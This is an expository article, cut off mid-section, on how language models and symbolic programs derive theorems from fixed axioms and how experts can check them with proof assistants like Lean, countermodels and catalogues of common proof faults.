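# Theorems that language models derive from fixed axioms: whether to trust them and how experts should check them

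## Axioms, derivations and three meanings of "correct"

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given a fixed list of axioms, or a set of rules that some authority has validated, it can write out deductions from them, and some of its conclusions will be new. Mathematicians have taken this furthest. In October 2026 the company OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers that its models had generated, about 45% of them with some code for a program that checks proofs. A sign error has since led to the retraction of three papers that came without such code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about computer-checked mathematics. In principle the same procedure works on statutes, eligibility rules or safety standards, if they are general statements with particular consequences.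 Most of the concepts needed to decide whether to believe the results are older than computers.

Axioms and derivations go back to Euclid, whose *Elements* starts from axioms and postulates and reaches each result by a chain of logical steps. According to Communications of the ACM, mathematicians, scientists and philosophers long regarded this method as the model of rigorous argument. An *axiom* is a statement that a reasoner may use without proving it. A *rule of inference* allows a reasoner to write down a new statement once earlier statements of a certain form are in place. The best known is modus ponens, which allows one to write "B" after "if A then B" and "A". The *axiom base* is the fixed set of axioms and rules of inference that a derivation may use without proof.

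About a century ago, the mathematician David Hilbert gave an exact definition of a proof. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates his definition, in which a proof is a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows by modus ponens from two earlier statements. Most working systems also allow temporary assumptions and a few more rules. A *derivation* is a finite list of statements, and it is *valid* if each statement is an axiom, an assumption, or the result of applying an allowed rule to earlier ones. A *theorem* is a statement that has a valid derivation from the axiom base. Until somebody shows that it has one, it is a candidate theorem.

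### A base with three rules

Suppose that a grant scheme for charities has these rules:

- R1: every registered charity may apply for a grant.
- R2: every charity with a waiver is registered.
- R3: no charity under investigation may be paid.

No rule mentions both waivers and applications, but the base determines how they are related. The derivation follows, with the reason for each line in brackets.

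1. Charity *c* has a waiver. (assumption; *c* may be any charity)
2. If *c* has a waiver, then *c* is registered. (R2, applied to *c*)
3. *c* is registered. (modus ponens, from lines 1 and 2)
4. If *c* is registered, then *c* may apply for a grant. (R1, applied to *c*)
5. *c* may apply for a grant. (modus ponens, from lines 3 and 4)
6. If *c* has a waiver, then *c* may apply for a grant. (lines 1 to 5; the assumption now lapses)
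7. Every charity with a waiver may apply for a grant. (line 6, since *c* was arbitrary)

The last two lines use rules that are less familiar than modus ponens. Line 6 uses the rule that anyone who derives B from an assumption A may conclude "if A then B" and drop the assumption. Line 7 generalises from *c* to all charities, which is allowed only if no premise still in force mentions *c*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) explains. The assumption about *c* was still in force at line 5, so generalising there would have broken the rule and produced a different claim, that every charity, without exception, may apply.

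Checking this list takes no knowledge of charities. A reader could replace "registered" and "waiver" with nonsense words and every step would still be valid, which is why a machine can do the checking. The derivation does not use R3, which concerns payment. Nothing in the base entitles a charity with a waiver to be paid, though it is easy to write an argument that seems to prove otherwise (a later section shows where such arguments fail).

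### What a valid derivation guarantees

The value of a derivation depends on *soundness*. A system of inference rules is sound if no derivation in it leads from true premises to a false conclusion. The usual rules of logic can be proved sound by showing that each rule, taken alone, never leads from truths to a falsehood. A derivation applies finitely many rules, one after another, so if its premises are true, its last line is true as well. Hence if R1 and R2 are true of the actual scheme, every charity with a waiver really may apply.

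Philosophers usually call an argument valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and sound if it is valid and its premises are also true (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Validity and Soundness*). In classical first-order logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not", "if", "every" and "some", this notion of validity and the step-by-step notion pick out the same arguments. This is because the rules are sound, which for rules means that they never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, and complete, which means that every valid argument has a derivation.

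Soundness guarantees a true conclusion only when the axioms are true. If the scheme's managers have been giving waivers to unregistered groups, R2 is false. The seven lines above are still valid, but their conclusion may be false, and a reader can't discover this by rereading the steps.

A worse failure is for the base to be *inconsistent*, meaning that some statement and its negation are both derivable from it. Suppose the managers add a fourth rule, that no charity under investigation may apply for a grant. The four rules do not yet contradict one another, since they can all hold if no registered charity is under investigation. But if the records then show that Oakfield, a registered charity, is under investigation, it follows from R1 that Oakfield may apply and from the new rule that it may not. The new rule does not override R1 as a lawyer might expect, because in classical logic adding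 premises never invalidates a derivation.

Anything follows from that pair of statements, for instance that Oakfield is owed a million pounds. To derive this, assume that Oakfield is not owed the money. We can still derive both that Oakfield may apply and that it may not. We may reject an assumption under which we can derive a contradiction, so it is not the case that Oakfield is not owed the money. Removing the double negation gives the claim that Oakfield is owed the money. The same argument works for any other statement. Logicians call this *ex falso quodlibet*, or explosion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy proves a corollary that is perhaps more useful in practice, that a base is consistent if and only if there is at least one statement it does not prove. An inconsistent base therefore proves every statement, so learning that it proves a particular theorem tells us nothing about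 that theorem. Ordinary mathematics accepts explosion, but some logicians object that the conclusion need have no connection with the premises, and they have built "paraconsistent" systems without it.

### Written proofs and formal proofs

Mathematicians do not write papers in the form of the seven lines above, and Nesterov knows of nobody who has ever tried to submit an article in Hilbert's style. DeDeo and Duede (2026) observe in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* that the proofs in leading journals leave many steps implicit, rely on background that the author expects the reader to have, and often contain local mistakes. Philosophers commonly explain why such proofs still justify their conclusions by saying that a good written proof indicates that a complete formal derivation exists. On this account, the reader does part of the checking by judging that each gap could be filled.

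In a *formal proof* nobody has to make that judgement, because every step is written out in a language with exact grammar. This makes formal proofs long. DeDeo and Duede compare the written proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result in combinatorics, with its formal version. The written proof has about 13,000 words and 17 labelled theorems, lemmas and similar items, while the formal one has at least 910 separate declarations. Writing formal proofs by hand took enormous labour. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, took about 20 work-years. It also reports that in 2026 Anthropic used AI to generate 13 million lines of formal proof for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

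Software that checks formal proofs is called a *proof assistant*. The one most popular among mathematicians is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft. Its central component is the *kernel*, which *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes as a program with the minimum machinery needed to construct expressions in Lean's logic and check them. For convenience, Lean also provides many *tactics*, small programs that search for proof steps. A bug in a tactic doesn't endanger the result, because each tactic has to produce a complete proof object, which the kernel then checks, as the Lean reference manual explains. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare that object to a certificate in cryptography, since it is checked the same way whether a person, a tactic or an AI system produced it. (Kernels have also had faults, which a later section covers.) Proofs in Lean usually build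 on *Mathlib*, a library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, with more than 700 contributors by Hales's count. It covers most of undergraduate mathematics and a good part of graduate school, according to Taylor (2026) in *Lean for the working mathematician*, and human experts have reviewed what goes into it.

The charity derivation fits into a few lines of Lean:

```
axiom Charity : Type
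axiom Registered : Charity → Prop
axiom HasWaiver : Charity → Prop
axiom MayApply : Charity → Prop
axiom R1 : ∀ c, Registered c → MayApply c
axiom R2 : ∀ c, HasWaiver c → Registered c

theorem waiver_may_apply : ∀ c, HasWaiver c → MayApply c :=
  fun c h => R1 c (R2 c h)
```

The symbol ∀ means "for every", the arrow between two statements means "if … then", and `Prop` is Lean's word for a statement. Everything between `theorem` and `:=` is the statement of the theorem, and the last line is its proof. Lean treats a proof as an object that a rule can take as input. Given any charity `c` and a proof `h` that it has a waiver, `R2` yields a proof that `c` is registered, and `R1` turns this into a proof that `c` may apply. The kernel checks that the object on the last line is a proof of the statement above it.

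Here the kernel certifies the theorem, which is not quite the same as certifying someone's written argument for it. DeDeo and Duede give a flawed version of Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime. It takes the product of all the numbers up to N and adds one. Since no number from 2 to N divides the result, the proof concludes that the result is prime. This doesn't follow, because for N = 5 the result is 121, which is 11 × 11. The theorem is still true, and Lean will accept a different proof of it without anyone learning that the written argument was wrong.

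### Three questions in one

Someone who asks whether a theorem is correct may be asking any of three questions, and evidence that answers one may be irrelevant to the others.

One meaning of "correct" is that the conclusion follows from the axioms. This is validity, and proof assistants are built to check it. *Theorem Proving in Lean*, a textbook for one such assistant, states that every step needs a justification "all the way down to basic axioms and rules".

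Another question is whether the theorem, as stated, means what people claim it means. In the Lean file above, `HasWaiver` is a bare name that nothing connects to a real charity's documents. If the person who wrote the file had a fee waiver in mind while the managers meant a waiver of the residency requirement, the kernel would still accept the proof. DeDeo and Duede describe an early attempt to formalise the law of quadratic reciprocity, a classical theorem about prime numbers, in which "prime" was defined so that there were no primes. The proof went through, even though the theorem as formalised applied to no numbers. *ProofStudio* (2026) applies software engineers' distinction between verification and validation to proof assistants. *Verification* establishes that a statement follows from its assumptions, and *validation* checks whether the statement captures what was intended. Validation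 needs a reader to compare the formal statement with the claim. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that this is usually much less work than checking the proof, since the statement and its definitions tend to be far shorter.

A proof assistant can show which axioms a theorem depends on, but not whether those axioms are right. Lean has a command that lists them, and for the charity theorem the list would include R1 and R2. Somebody who knows the grant scheme must judge whether those rules are true of it. According to the *Axioms* chapter of Lean's manual, Lean cannot even check that new axioms are consistent with one another, and a single line declaring a falsehood as an axiom is enough to prove that 2 = 5.

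An axiom that looks reasonable can make a system inconsistent. The same chapter discusses a respected principle from the theory of programming languages, which says that a function that works on lists of any type must treat every type alike. Adding this principle to Lean as an axiom produces a contradiction, because Lean's standard axioms imply that every statement is either true or false, and they let one define a function that empties lists of natural numbers and leaves all other lists unchanged.

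This question matters more in some fields than in others. Most theorems in Lean rest on three standard axioms that mathematicians have studied for a long time. Hales cites 1997 work by Benjamin Werner showing that one can translate ordinary set theory into Lean's kind of logic and, with some extra assumptions about very large sets, translate a version of that logic back. Anyone who accepts set theory therefore has little more to worry about. When the axioms describe rules about charities or a physical system, errors are probably most likely in the axioms themselves, which can be consistent and still false. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) proposes accepting an AI-written proof if it compiles, proves the intended statement, leaves no gaps and "relies only on the accepted axioms". That test is sensible, but it is only as reliable as people's earlier decision about which axioms to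 accept.

A language model working alone does not guarantee that a derivation is correct in any of the three senses. It computes which continuation of a text is likely without checking any sentence against the axiom base, so it may write "therefore" where the conclusion doesn't follow, slightly alter a theorem, or add an extra premise. Naskręcki (2026) states in *VIASM Mini-Course · Hanoi 2026 · Lecture 6* that a proof assistant gives a guarantee relative to its kernel, while a chatbot's proof in ordinary language gives none.

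## How language models derive new theorems

Methods for deriving theorems with a language model differ mainly in how much they leave to the model. At one extreme, the model writes both the theorem and the proof, and no program checks either. At the other, a symbolic program makes every deduction and the model only selects or explains results. Methods that leave less to the model give stronger guarantees, but so far they have produced simpler mathematics.

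### Proofs in ordinary language

The simplest method is to put the axioms or definitions in a prompt and ask for a theorem and its proof in English. Nothing restricts the model to those axioms or definitions, so its proof may rely on an unstated fact from its training data.

In *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean*, Kasaura, Onda and colleagues (2025) tested the proving step on a theorem from topology, which states that the overlap of any two *alpha-open* sets is alpha-open. A set is alpha-open if it lies inside the interior of the closure of its interior. The *interior* of a set consists of the points that have some room around them inside the set, and the *closure* adds the points on the set's edge. The researchers prompted two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, 16 times each to prove the theorem. Ten of GPT-4o's responses stated that the theorem was false,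 and the other six were invalid proofs. All 16 of o3's responses stated that it was false.

One of GPT-4o's proofs fails only at the end. The goal is to show that A ∩ B lies inside f(A ∩ B), where f(S) is the interior of the closure of the interior of S. The proof places both sets inside the same larger set. Its last step is that A ∩ B therefore lies inside f(A ∩ B), which doesn't follow, because two sets can lie inside a third without either containing the other.

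These models are old, and Kasaura and colleagues avoided GPT-5 because it did too well on their problems from the start. In 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as Gangloff (2026) recounts in *What makes a theorem interesting?* Mathematicians have since checked the counterexample. The method can evidently reach important results, but the assurance comes from whoever checks them. (The next section covers how often unchecked proofs fail.)

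### Formal proofs that a checker can reject

A model can instead write in a formal language, so that a program can check what it writes. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) describes an early system of this kind, GPT-f. It wrote proofs in Metamath, a formal language in which every step substitutes expressions for the variables of an axiom or earlier theorem.

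GPT-f worked backwards from the statement to be proved. To prove 3 + 2 = 5, for example, one can use the theorem that if A = B and B = C, then A = C, but one has to choose B. Choosing 4 + 1 leaves two smaller goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5, and the second is the definition of 5. A mechanical search has no good way of finding a term like B, so the language model proposed 32 possible steps for each goal, and a verifier rejected those that did not fit the goal.

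GPT-f proved 56% of a test set of about 1,000 theorems, compared with 21% for the best earlier system. It also found shorter proofs of 23 known theorems, which the Metamath community accepted into its library. But people had already stated all these theorems.

Work on generating new mathematics grew quickly afterwards. *Mathematical Scientific Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Jansari, Toxtli Hernandez et al., 2026) found 32 studies published by the end of 2025, half of them in that year. Some of the best-known systems do not derive theorems from axioms. In AlphaEvolve, for example, language models write and improve programs that search for mathematical objects. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49, which anyone can confirm by multiplying out.

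A formal proof that the checker accepts has the guarantee of validity described in the previous section. But a model that chooses both the statement and the proof can pass the check by picking an easy statement to prove.

### Separating conjectures from proofs

Kasaura and colleagues dealt with this by splitting the work in two. Their Conjecturing-Proving Loop runs as follows:

1. A person writes a starting library, which is a Lean file of definitions.
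2. A model acting as *conjecturer* reads the library and writes new statements in Lean, with the placeholder `sorry` where each proof should go. Its instructions say that the statements need not be true.
3. Lean checks that each statement is well formed. It then runs a command called `exact?`, which looks for an existing theorem that settles the statement at once. If it finds one in Mathlib, in the library or among the conjectures already accepted, the program drops the statement as not new.
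4. A model acting as *prover* reads the library and attempts a proof. If Lean rejects it, the prover receives the error message and tries again, up to 16 times. It can also stop early if it judges the statement unprovable.
5. Each proved theorem joins the library together with its proof, and the loop returns to step 2.

Theorems enter the library only after Lean has accepted their proofs, so they have the same guarantee as any other theorem proved in Lean, and false conjectures only waste time. A conjecture that the prover leaves unresolved may still be true.

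For comparison, Kasaura and colleagues built a single loop in which the model writes a statement and its proof together. The model again gets error messages and up to 16 attempts, but it can change the statement between attempts. They ran each method 20 times with o3, with a budget of 14 million tokens (short pieces of text) per run. The starting library defined three kinds of set that Mathlib did not contain, including alpha-open sets. They labelled these P1, P2 and P3 so that o3 could not recall facts about them by name. The target was the theorem about overlaps that o3 had said, in English, was false.

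The single loop produced 328 theorems per run, against 106 for the two-stage loop, but it never found the target. The two-stage loop found it in 5 of its 20 runs. If the two methods were equally good, a result this favourable to the two-stage loop would occur about 2.4% of the time, or 4.7% counting equally large differences in either direction. This is decent but not overwhelming evidence that the two-stage loop is better. Its theorems also tended to have longer proofs, which supports the same conclusion.

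Let s(T) be the probability that the model proposes a statement T, and r(T) the probability that one attempt at proving T succeeds. If the single loop makes one attempt per statement, it produces T with probability s(T)r(T). A loop that makes up to N attempts produces T with probability s(T)(1 − (1 − r(T))^N), which depends much less on how hard T is.

Suppose a model proposes easy and hard statements equally often, and an attempt succeeds half the time on an easy statement and 1% of the time on a hard one. In 1,000 attempts, the single loop proves about 250 easy theorems and 5 hard ones. With N = 16, the two-stage loop covers only about 119 statements in the same number of attempts. It proves nearly all of the roughly 59 easy ones and about 15% of the hard ones, or almost 9, so it finds far fewer theorems in total but more hard ones.

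The growing library also seems to help. Kasaura and colleagues had o3 prove 2,123 of the loop's theorems again. It succeeded on 99% of them when it could read the library as it had stood at the time, and on 91% when it could read only the definitions. It proved the target theorem in 7 of 80 attempts with a library and in none of 80 without one. These comparisons somewhat favor the library, because they use theorems that o3 had already proved with those same libraries available. Still, the failure of all 80 attempts without a library is striking. The proof that Kasaura and colleagues print uses none of the library's theorems as lemmas, so the model apparently picked up ways of arguing from the earlier proofs.

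Later systems add ways to discard false conjectures before trying to prove them. *AutoGraphForge* (2026), a system for graph theory, first searches for counterexamples, then translates the surviving conjectures into Lean and passes them to two language models trained to write proofs. *MathlibLemma* (2026) has a model propose lemmas that seem to be missing from Mathlib, and a judge model discards those it labels false. Unlike a counterexample, the judge's label doesn't prove that a lemma is false, so this step may discard true ones.

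### Starting from the axioms alone

The models in these loops have read human mathematics, so it is hard to tell how much of a discovery comes from the axioms and how much from memory. Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, removed the human mathematics. Their agent is a small neural network with the same general design as a language model, but it has never seen any human text. It starts with modus ponens and three axioms, in which → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not":

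- Ax1: A → (B → A)
- Ax2: (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))
- Ax3: (¬A → ¬B) → (B → A)

Any formula may replace A, B or C. These axioms are enough to derive every valid formula of propositional logic, which is first-order logic without "every" and "some".

The agent builds its proofs on a *stack*, a pile of formulas that it can change only at the top. It has four moves. It can put any of the three axioms on the pile, or it can apply modus ponens to the top two formulas and replace them with the conclusion. Five moves are enough to prove A → A:

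1. Add Ax1 in the form A → (B → A).
2. Add Ax1 in the form A → ((B → A) → A).
3. Add Ax2 in the form (A → ((B → A) → A)) → ((A → (B → A)) → (A → A)).
4. Apply modus ponens to the top two formulas, which gives (A → (B → A)) → (A → A).
5. Apply modus ponens again, which leaves only A → A.

Deriving theorems from fixed axioms is harder than it looks. In an example from *ATG* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 tries to derive A → A from such axioms but misquotes one of them, as well as one of its own earlier lines.

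Whenever the stack holds exactly one formula, that formula is a theorem and the moves so far are its proof. An attempt that misses its goal may therefore prove another theorem, and the agent trains on that proof as if that theorem had been the goal. One generation of training has 25 rounds of 8,192 attempts, with at most seven moves per attempt.

Seven moves limit what the agent can prove, so after each generation the program turns some of the theorems into new moves. It first drops any theorem that is a special case of another. For example, (A → B) → (A → B) is A → A with A → B in place of A. It then ranks the rest by how reliably the agent can prove them again, with the least reliable first. If the agent has proved a theorem m of the n times it was the goal, the theorem's score is (m + 1)/(n + 2), and lower scores rank higher. A theorem that the agent cannot reliably prove again is worth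 keeping because using it as a single move saves a difficult search. The added 1 and 2 stop a theorem from ranking too high after one or two failures. Over six generations the program added 38 such lemmas.

The agent found tens of thousands of theorems, including 30% of a set of 30 problems derived from a logic textbook by Stephen Kleene. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning effort, solved about 23% of the problems when it had to write proofs in the same system. The comparison favours the agent because it made over a million moves in each generation, while GPT-5 had one try at each problem. Ota and colleagues do not claim that their agent is the better prover.

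In their more informative test, they gave the 38 lemmas to GPT-4o and to versions of GPT-5, and every model solved more problems than before. One of the lemmas that helped, ¬A → (A → B), is a form of the explosion principle. Another, (A → (B → C)) → (D → ((A → B) → (A → C))), is Ax2 with an unused assumption D inserted. I suspect few textbook authors would record the second lemma, but GPT-5 used both in a proof that it had failed to find without them.

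Every theorem found this way comes with a list of moves that leads back to the three axioms, and logicians have long known that this system is sound. But propositional logic is unusually easy to work in, because a truth table can show whether any formula is a theorem. Ota and colleagues have not yet tried the method on a richer system such as set theory.

### Leaving the deductions to a symbolic program

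Programs can deduce consequences by fixed rules without a neural network. Quesnel and Sileo (2025) used one such program, E, in *Saturation-Driven Dataset Generation for LLM Mathematical Reasoning in the TPTP Ecosystem*. They gave E sets of axioms from TPTP, a standard library for such programs, but no particular theorem to prove. E applied its rules of inference to the axioms, then to the results, and continued until it ran out of time. This process, called *saturation*, yields a graph that links each new formula to the formulas from which E derived it.

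No language model takes part in this process. Quesnel and Sileo describe the theorems as valid by construction, which is right as long as E has no relevant bug. Such bugs are harder to rule out in a large program like E than in a small kernel. Quesnel and Sileo used the theorems to make test questions for language models, and a second prover, Vampire, worked out the correct answers.

Saturation searches in every direction that the rules allow. Sergeev (2026), in *Generative Logic*, describes a program that limits the search by listing conjectures first. Starting from the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, it combined definitions into 465 conjectures. It tested each against small tables of facts such as 3 + 4 = 7, and 62 passed. The prover finished with 83 theorems, more than the 62 conjectures, presumably because it also keeps reworded versions. The program then found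 that 56 of these theorems followed from the other 27, which include the commutative, associative and distributive laws of arithmetic. A second run started from those 27 and proved Gauss's formula for adding up the first n numbers, in the form n(n + 1) = 2(1 + 2 + … + n). Everything took about ten minutes on a consumer computer. A checker that shares no code with the prover made 34,320 checks of individual steps and found no errors.

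A person chose the definitions for each run and the general form of the conjectures, and those choices supply much of what is needed to reach Gauss's formula. Sergeev's point that nobody asked for these theorems is therefore true only of the individual statements. The program fills in its tables with a shortcut that is not strictly valid. A wrong entry could make it discard a true conjecture but not accept a false theorem, because the proofs do not use the tables. Language models have only a peripheral role in this system. In one trial, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote definitions and settings for it.

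In the system that Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *Δ1-LLM*, a language model has a role at both ends. It reads a text and extracts the names of conditions from it. A program called Δ1 turns the names into theorems, and the model then explains and ranks them. Δ1 does not search for proofs because it always fills in the same template. For two names, *p* and *q*, the template gives three statements:

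- *p*
- if *p*, then *q*
- not both *p* and *q*

These cannot all be true, whatever *p* and *q* mean, so any two of them disprove the third. The template for a longer list of names works the same way. Xu and colleagues rightly say that the resulting theorems are valid.

The trouble is that the template uses only the names and ignores what the text says about them. Suppose that the model extracts "has a waiver" and "is registered" from the rules of the charity scheme in the previous section. Δ1 will then produce the statement that a charity cannot both have a waiver and be registered, which is not a rule of the scheme and does not follow from its rules. The contradiction comes from the template, so it is no evidence of a conflict in the rules. The model makes no deductions here, but any connection between the theorem and the text depends on it entirely. (A later section discusses the use of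 Δ1 in compliance work.)

### Finding the theorems worth keeping

A system with a reliable checker can produce an unlimited number of valid theorems, but most of them will be worthless. For example, a short script in *Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) generated and verified an equation that amounts to 1 + 1 = 2, written using Euler's identity, the golden ratio, the gamma function and the zeta function.

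Li and colleagues also proved that a better checker will not solve this problem. In their mathematical model, each output is false, trivial or valuable. A checker identifies the false ones, but the generator can learn what is valuable only from examples in the existing literature. Suppose the literature contains a share α of all valuable statements. In the hardest cases, a generator that produces only finitely many trivial theorems can guarantee coverage of at most α/2 of the valuable statements. One that produces infinitely many can cover 1 − α/2, and the trivial theorems can be a vanishing share of its output, about √N of the first N statements. If α is 40%, these limits are 20% and 80%. These results concern worst cases and infinite runs, so they don't estimate how much trivia a real system has to produce, but they suggest that a system that explores widely will need a filter after the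 checker.

The simplest filters remove theorems that are already known or very easy. According to *Beyond Correctness* (2026), the LeanConjecturer system generated 12,289 conjectures and kept the 3,776 that were well formed, that `exact?` could not find in Mathlib, and that `aesop`, a Lean tactic for routine proofs, could not prove. Such filters can identify a theorem as known only if it is in the formal library. The theorem about alpha-open sets counted as new in Kasaura and colleagues' experiment, although it appeared in a mathematics journal in 1965. A slightly disguised consequence of known theorems can also pass if its proof is not routine.

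Other systems score the theorems that remain. Quesnel and Sileo used the program AGInTRater, which penalises cumbersome formulas and rewards those that connect concepts rarely found together in the axioms. It also rates a theorem as useful if a large share of the formulas derived from it are interesting. Quesnel and Sileo do not claim that these scores match human judgement. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), a language model writes scoring rules as short programs and improves them. These rules led to the discovery of more concepts in elementary number theory and finite fields than hand-written rules did.

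One can also measure a theorem's usefulness by how much it shortens other proofs. In 2024, Lin and colleagues proposed a benchmark that does this. Its main score is the average length of the shortest proofs for a set of problems, minus the average length once the new theorems are available, minus the number of new theorems. The last term penalises a system that adds too many theorems. In their example, one added lemma shortens a proof from seven steps to four. Their best system had little success in finding the theorems that people had chosen to record. On one of the three test sets, it generated about 30,000 theorems, and only 1.18% matched theorems in the human-written library.

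Ota and colleagues' test, two years later, is more direct because it measures whether the lemmas help a different model prove theorems. Both measures depend on the choice of problems, and neither shows whether a mathematician would care about the theorem.

Gangloff studied that question using theorems that mathematicians had singled out in Mathlib, by naming them, listing them among a file's main results or including them in lists of important theorems. Each of these theorems was paired with one from the same subfield that had not been singled out. A good measure of interest should usually rank the singled-out theorem higher, and guessing would do so half the time. For the main results, the ratio of proof length to statement length ranked 69% of pairs correctly. A combination of features computable as soon as a theorem has a proof reached 78%. A language model given only the statement reached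 76%, and the features and the model together reached 81%.

How often later proofs used a theorem was a poor guide, at 58%, and adding it to the other features did not help. An automated discovery system can therefore judge its theorems without waiting to see whether anyone uses them. It counted in a theorem's favour if its proof was deep, drew on several subfields and was long relative to the statement.

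However, human reviewers had already accepted everything in Mathlib, so these figures measure how well one can rank worthwhile theorems. Picking them out from a large number of trivial ones may be a different problem. The disguised version of 1 + 1 = 2 might well score highly for breadth because it draws on several areas of mathematics, and a generator tuned to maximise such a score could produce many more like it.

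## Derivations that look right but do not follow

A trivial theorem wastes a reader's time but does little other harm. When no program checks the steps, a model can also write a *plausible but invalid derivation*, which a competent reader may accept even though at least one step does not follow. Plausibility depends partly on the reader, since a mathematician from a neighbouring field may miss a fault that a specialist notices at once.

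An invalid derivation can have a true conclusion, like the flawed version of Euclid's proof in the first section. A faulty step therefore doesn't show that the conclusion is false, and the derivation remains invalid even if a reader confirms the conclusion by other means. Once the fault is found, a statement with no other proof is a candidate theorem again. This hardly matters for a famous theorem, which has other proofs, but the derivation is usually the only reason to believe a new one.

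### Refuting a conclusion with a situation

The charity scheme in the first section has three rules: every registered charity may apply for a grant (R1), every charity with a waiver is registered (R2), and no charity under investigation may be paid (R3). It doesn't follow that every charity that may apply is registered, though this is an easy mistake to make. A counterexample is a scheme whose only charity, Larkrise, is unregistered, has no waiver and is not under investigation. The managers let it apply because it runs the only food bank in its town. This breaks none of the rules, since they only concern charities that are registered, have a waiver or are under investigation.

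One such situation, which logicians call a *countermodel*, is enough to show that no valid derivation leads from R1, R2 and R3 to this conclusion. The rules of inference are sound, so a valid derivation from statements that are true in a situation cannot reach a statement that is false in it. Anyone who receives a twenty-page argument for the conclusion can therefore reject it without finding the faulty step.

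The rules also do not imply that a charity under investigation may not apply, though that conclusion is tempting. This time, suppose the only charity is Oakfield, which is registered, has no waiver and is under investigation. It may apply, as R1 requires, and may not be paid, as R3 requires. All three rules hold, but the conclusion is false. A real scheme might work this way, accepting applications during an investigation and withholding payment until it ends.

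The two situations show only that the three rules do not settle these matters. We cannot infer anything from either situation about the actual scheme, in which every applicant may happen to be registered. Managers who want to keep out charities under investigation will have to write another rule.

Failing to find a countermodel is only weak evidence that a conclusion follows. In first-order logic, every conclusion that doesn't follow has a countermodel, but it may contain infinitely many objects, and no general method is sure to find it. A countermodel also can't expose a bad proof of a genuine theorem, because the theorem is true in every situation in which the axioms are true. A reader can instead test a single step of the proof by looking for a case in which the lines it relies on are true and the new line is false, such as N = 5 in the flawed version of Euclid's proof.

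### Where the steps fail

The table gives a short example of each of seven common faults. These faults are easy to see in one sentence but much harder when ten pages separate the premise from the conclusion.

| Fault | Invalid argument | Why it does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed implication | Every registered charity may apply. Larkrise may apply, so Larkrise is registered. | R1 does not say that only registered charities may apply. |
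| Swapped quantifiers | Every whole number has a larger one, so some whole number is larger than all the others. | The larger number is a different one each time. |
| Cited result whose conditions are not met | A continuous function on a closed interval has a greatest value, so 1/x has one between 0 and 1. | 1/x has no value at 0, so the theorem does not apply. |
| Hidden premise from outside the base | Oakfield is under investigation and may not be paid, so it may not apply. | No rule bars a charity from applying because it may not be paid. |
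| Circularity | The angles of every triangle add up to 180°, so Euclid's parallel postulate is true. | The usual proof about the angles uses the parallel postulate. |
| Omitted case | If ax = bx, dividing by x gives a = b. | x may be 0. |
| Sign error | S is at least 3, so 3 − S is at least 0. | If S is 5, then 3 − S is −2. |

A derivation, as the first section defines it, cannot be circular, because each line may use only the lines above it. But a written proof can hide circularity by citing results proved elsewhere. Hidden premises are probably a greater danger than circularity when the axioms are rules about charities or benefits, because a reader who knows how such schemes usually work may supply the missing rule without noticing.

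Several of these faults appear in *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 5,062 proofs that six language models wrote for 1,010 problems from mathematics competitions. In one proof, DeepSeek-R1 had a sum of three fractions, X, built from numbers whose product is 1. It had shown that X is at least 3 − S/3, where S is another sum, and that S is at least 3. It then concluded that X is at least 2, which does not follow, because S being at least 3 makes 3 − S/3 *at most* 2. The conclusion is true for positive numbers, as a short proof by another route shows, so a reader who tested it on a few of them would have found nothing wrong.

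Another proof, by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, misapplies the elementary theorem about isosceles triangles. In a triangle PBD with PB = PD, the angles at B and D are equal. The model correctly identified BD as the base but then treated the angles at P and D as equal. That would require BD = PB, which the model had not shown.

In more than 15 of its solutions, Gemini also cited geometry problem G8 from the 2004 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Often the problem it was solving had nothing to do with geometry, and the citation appears where the model seems to have got stuck. In a problem about contestants who move forward in a queue, Gemini substituted one of its equations into another, obtained an identity, remarked that this did not help, and then cited the "solution notes" to G8 for its next step. A reader who doesn't look up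 the reference could mistake it for an ordinary citation that supports the step.

Models also generalised from a few cases. Grok 3 Mini had to prove that certain points lie on a circle for every acute triangle. It dealt with the equilateral triangle, mentioned calculations for one other triangle, attributed the mismatches to rounding, and concluded that the claim held in general.

### Reasoning from the axioms or from memory

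Language models, like human readers, may be prone to hidden premises because they have learned so much about the subjects that axioms describe. Experts can test how far a model depends on this knowledge by giving everything in the axiom base a meaningless name, which leaves the logic unchanged.

Lixing Li (2026), in *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, tested models on a disguised version of the Natural Number Game, in which players use Lean to prove the basic facts of arithmetic from the Peano axioms. The *Obfuscated Natural Number Game* replaces names such as `add` and `succ` (short for "successor", the next number) with strings of random characters. For each theorem, a model received the disguised definitions and axioms, the earlier theorems, and a list of basic tactics. It could not use Mathlib or the tactics that automate arithmetic. It had to write a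 plan in English and then a proof for Lean to check.

The game has 68 theorems, and Li used six levels of noise, from the original names to completely random ones. At the levels between, a program replaced about 2% to 57% of the characters and inserted or deleted a few others. Five models tried every theorem five times at each level.

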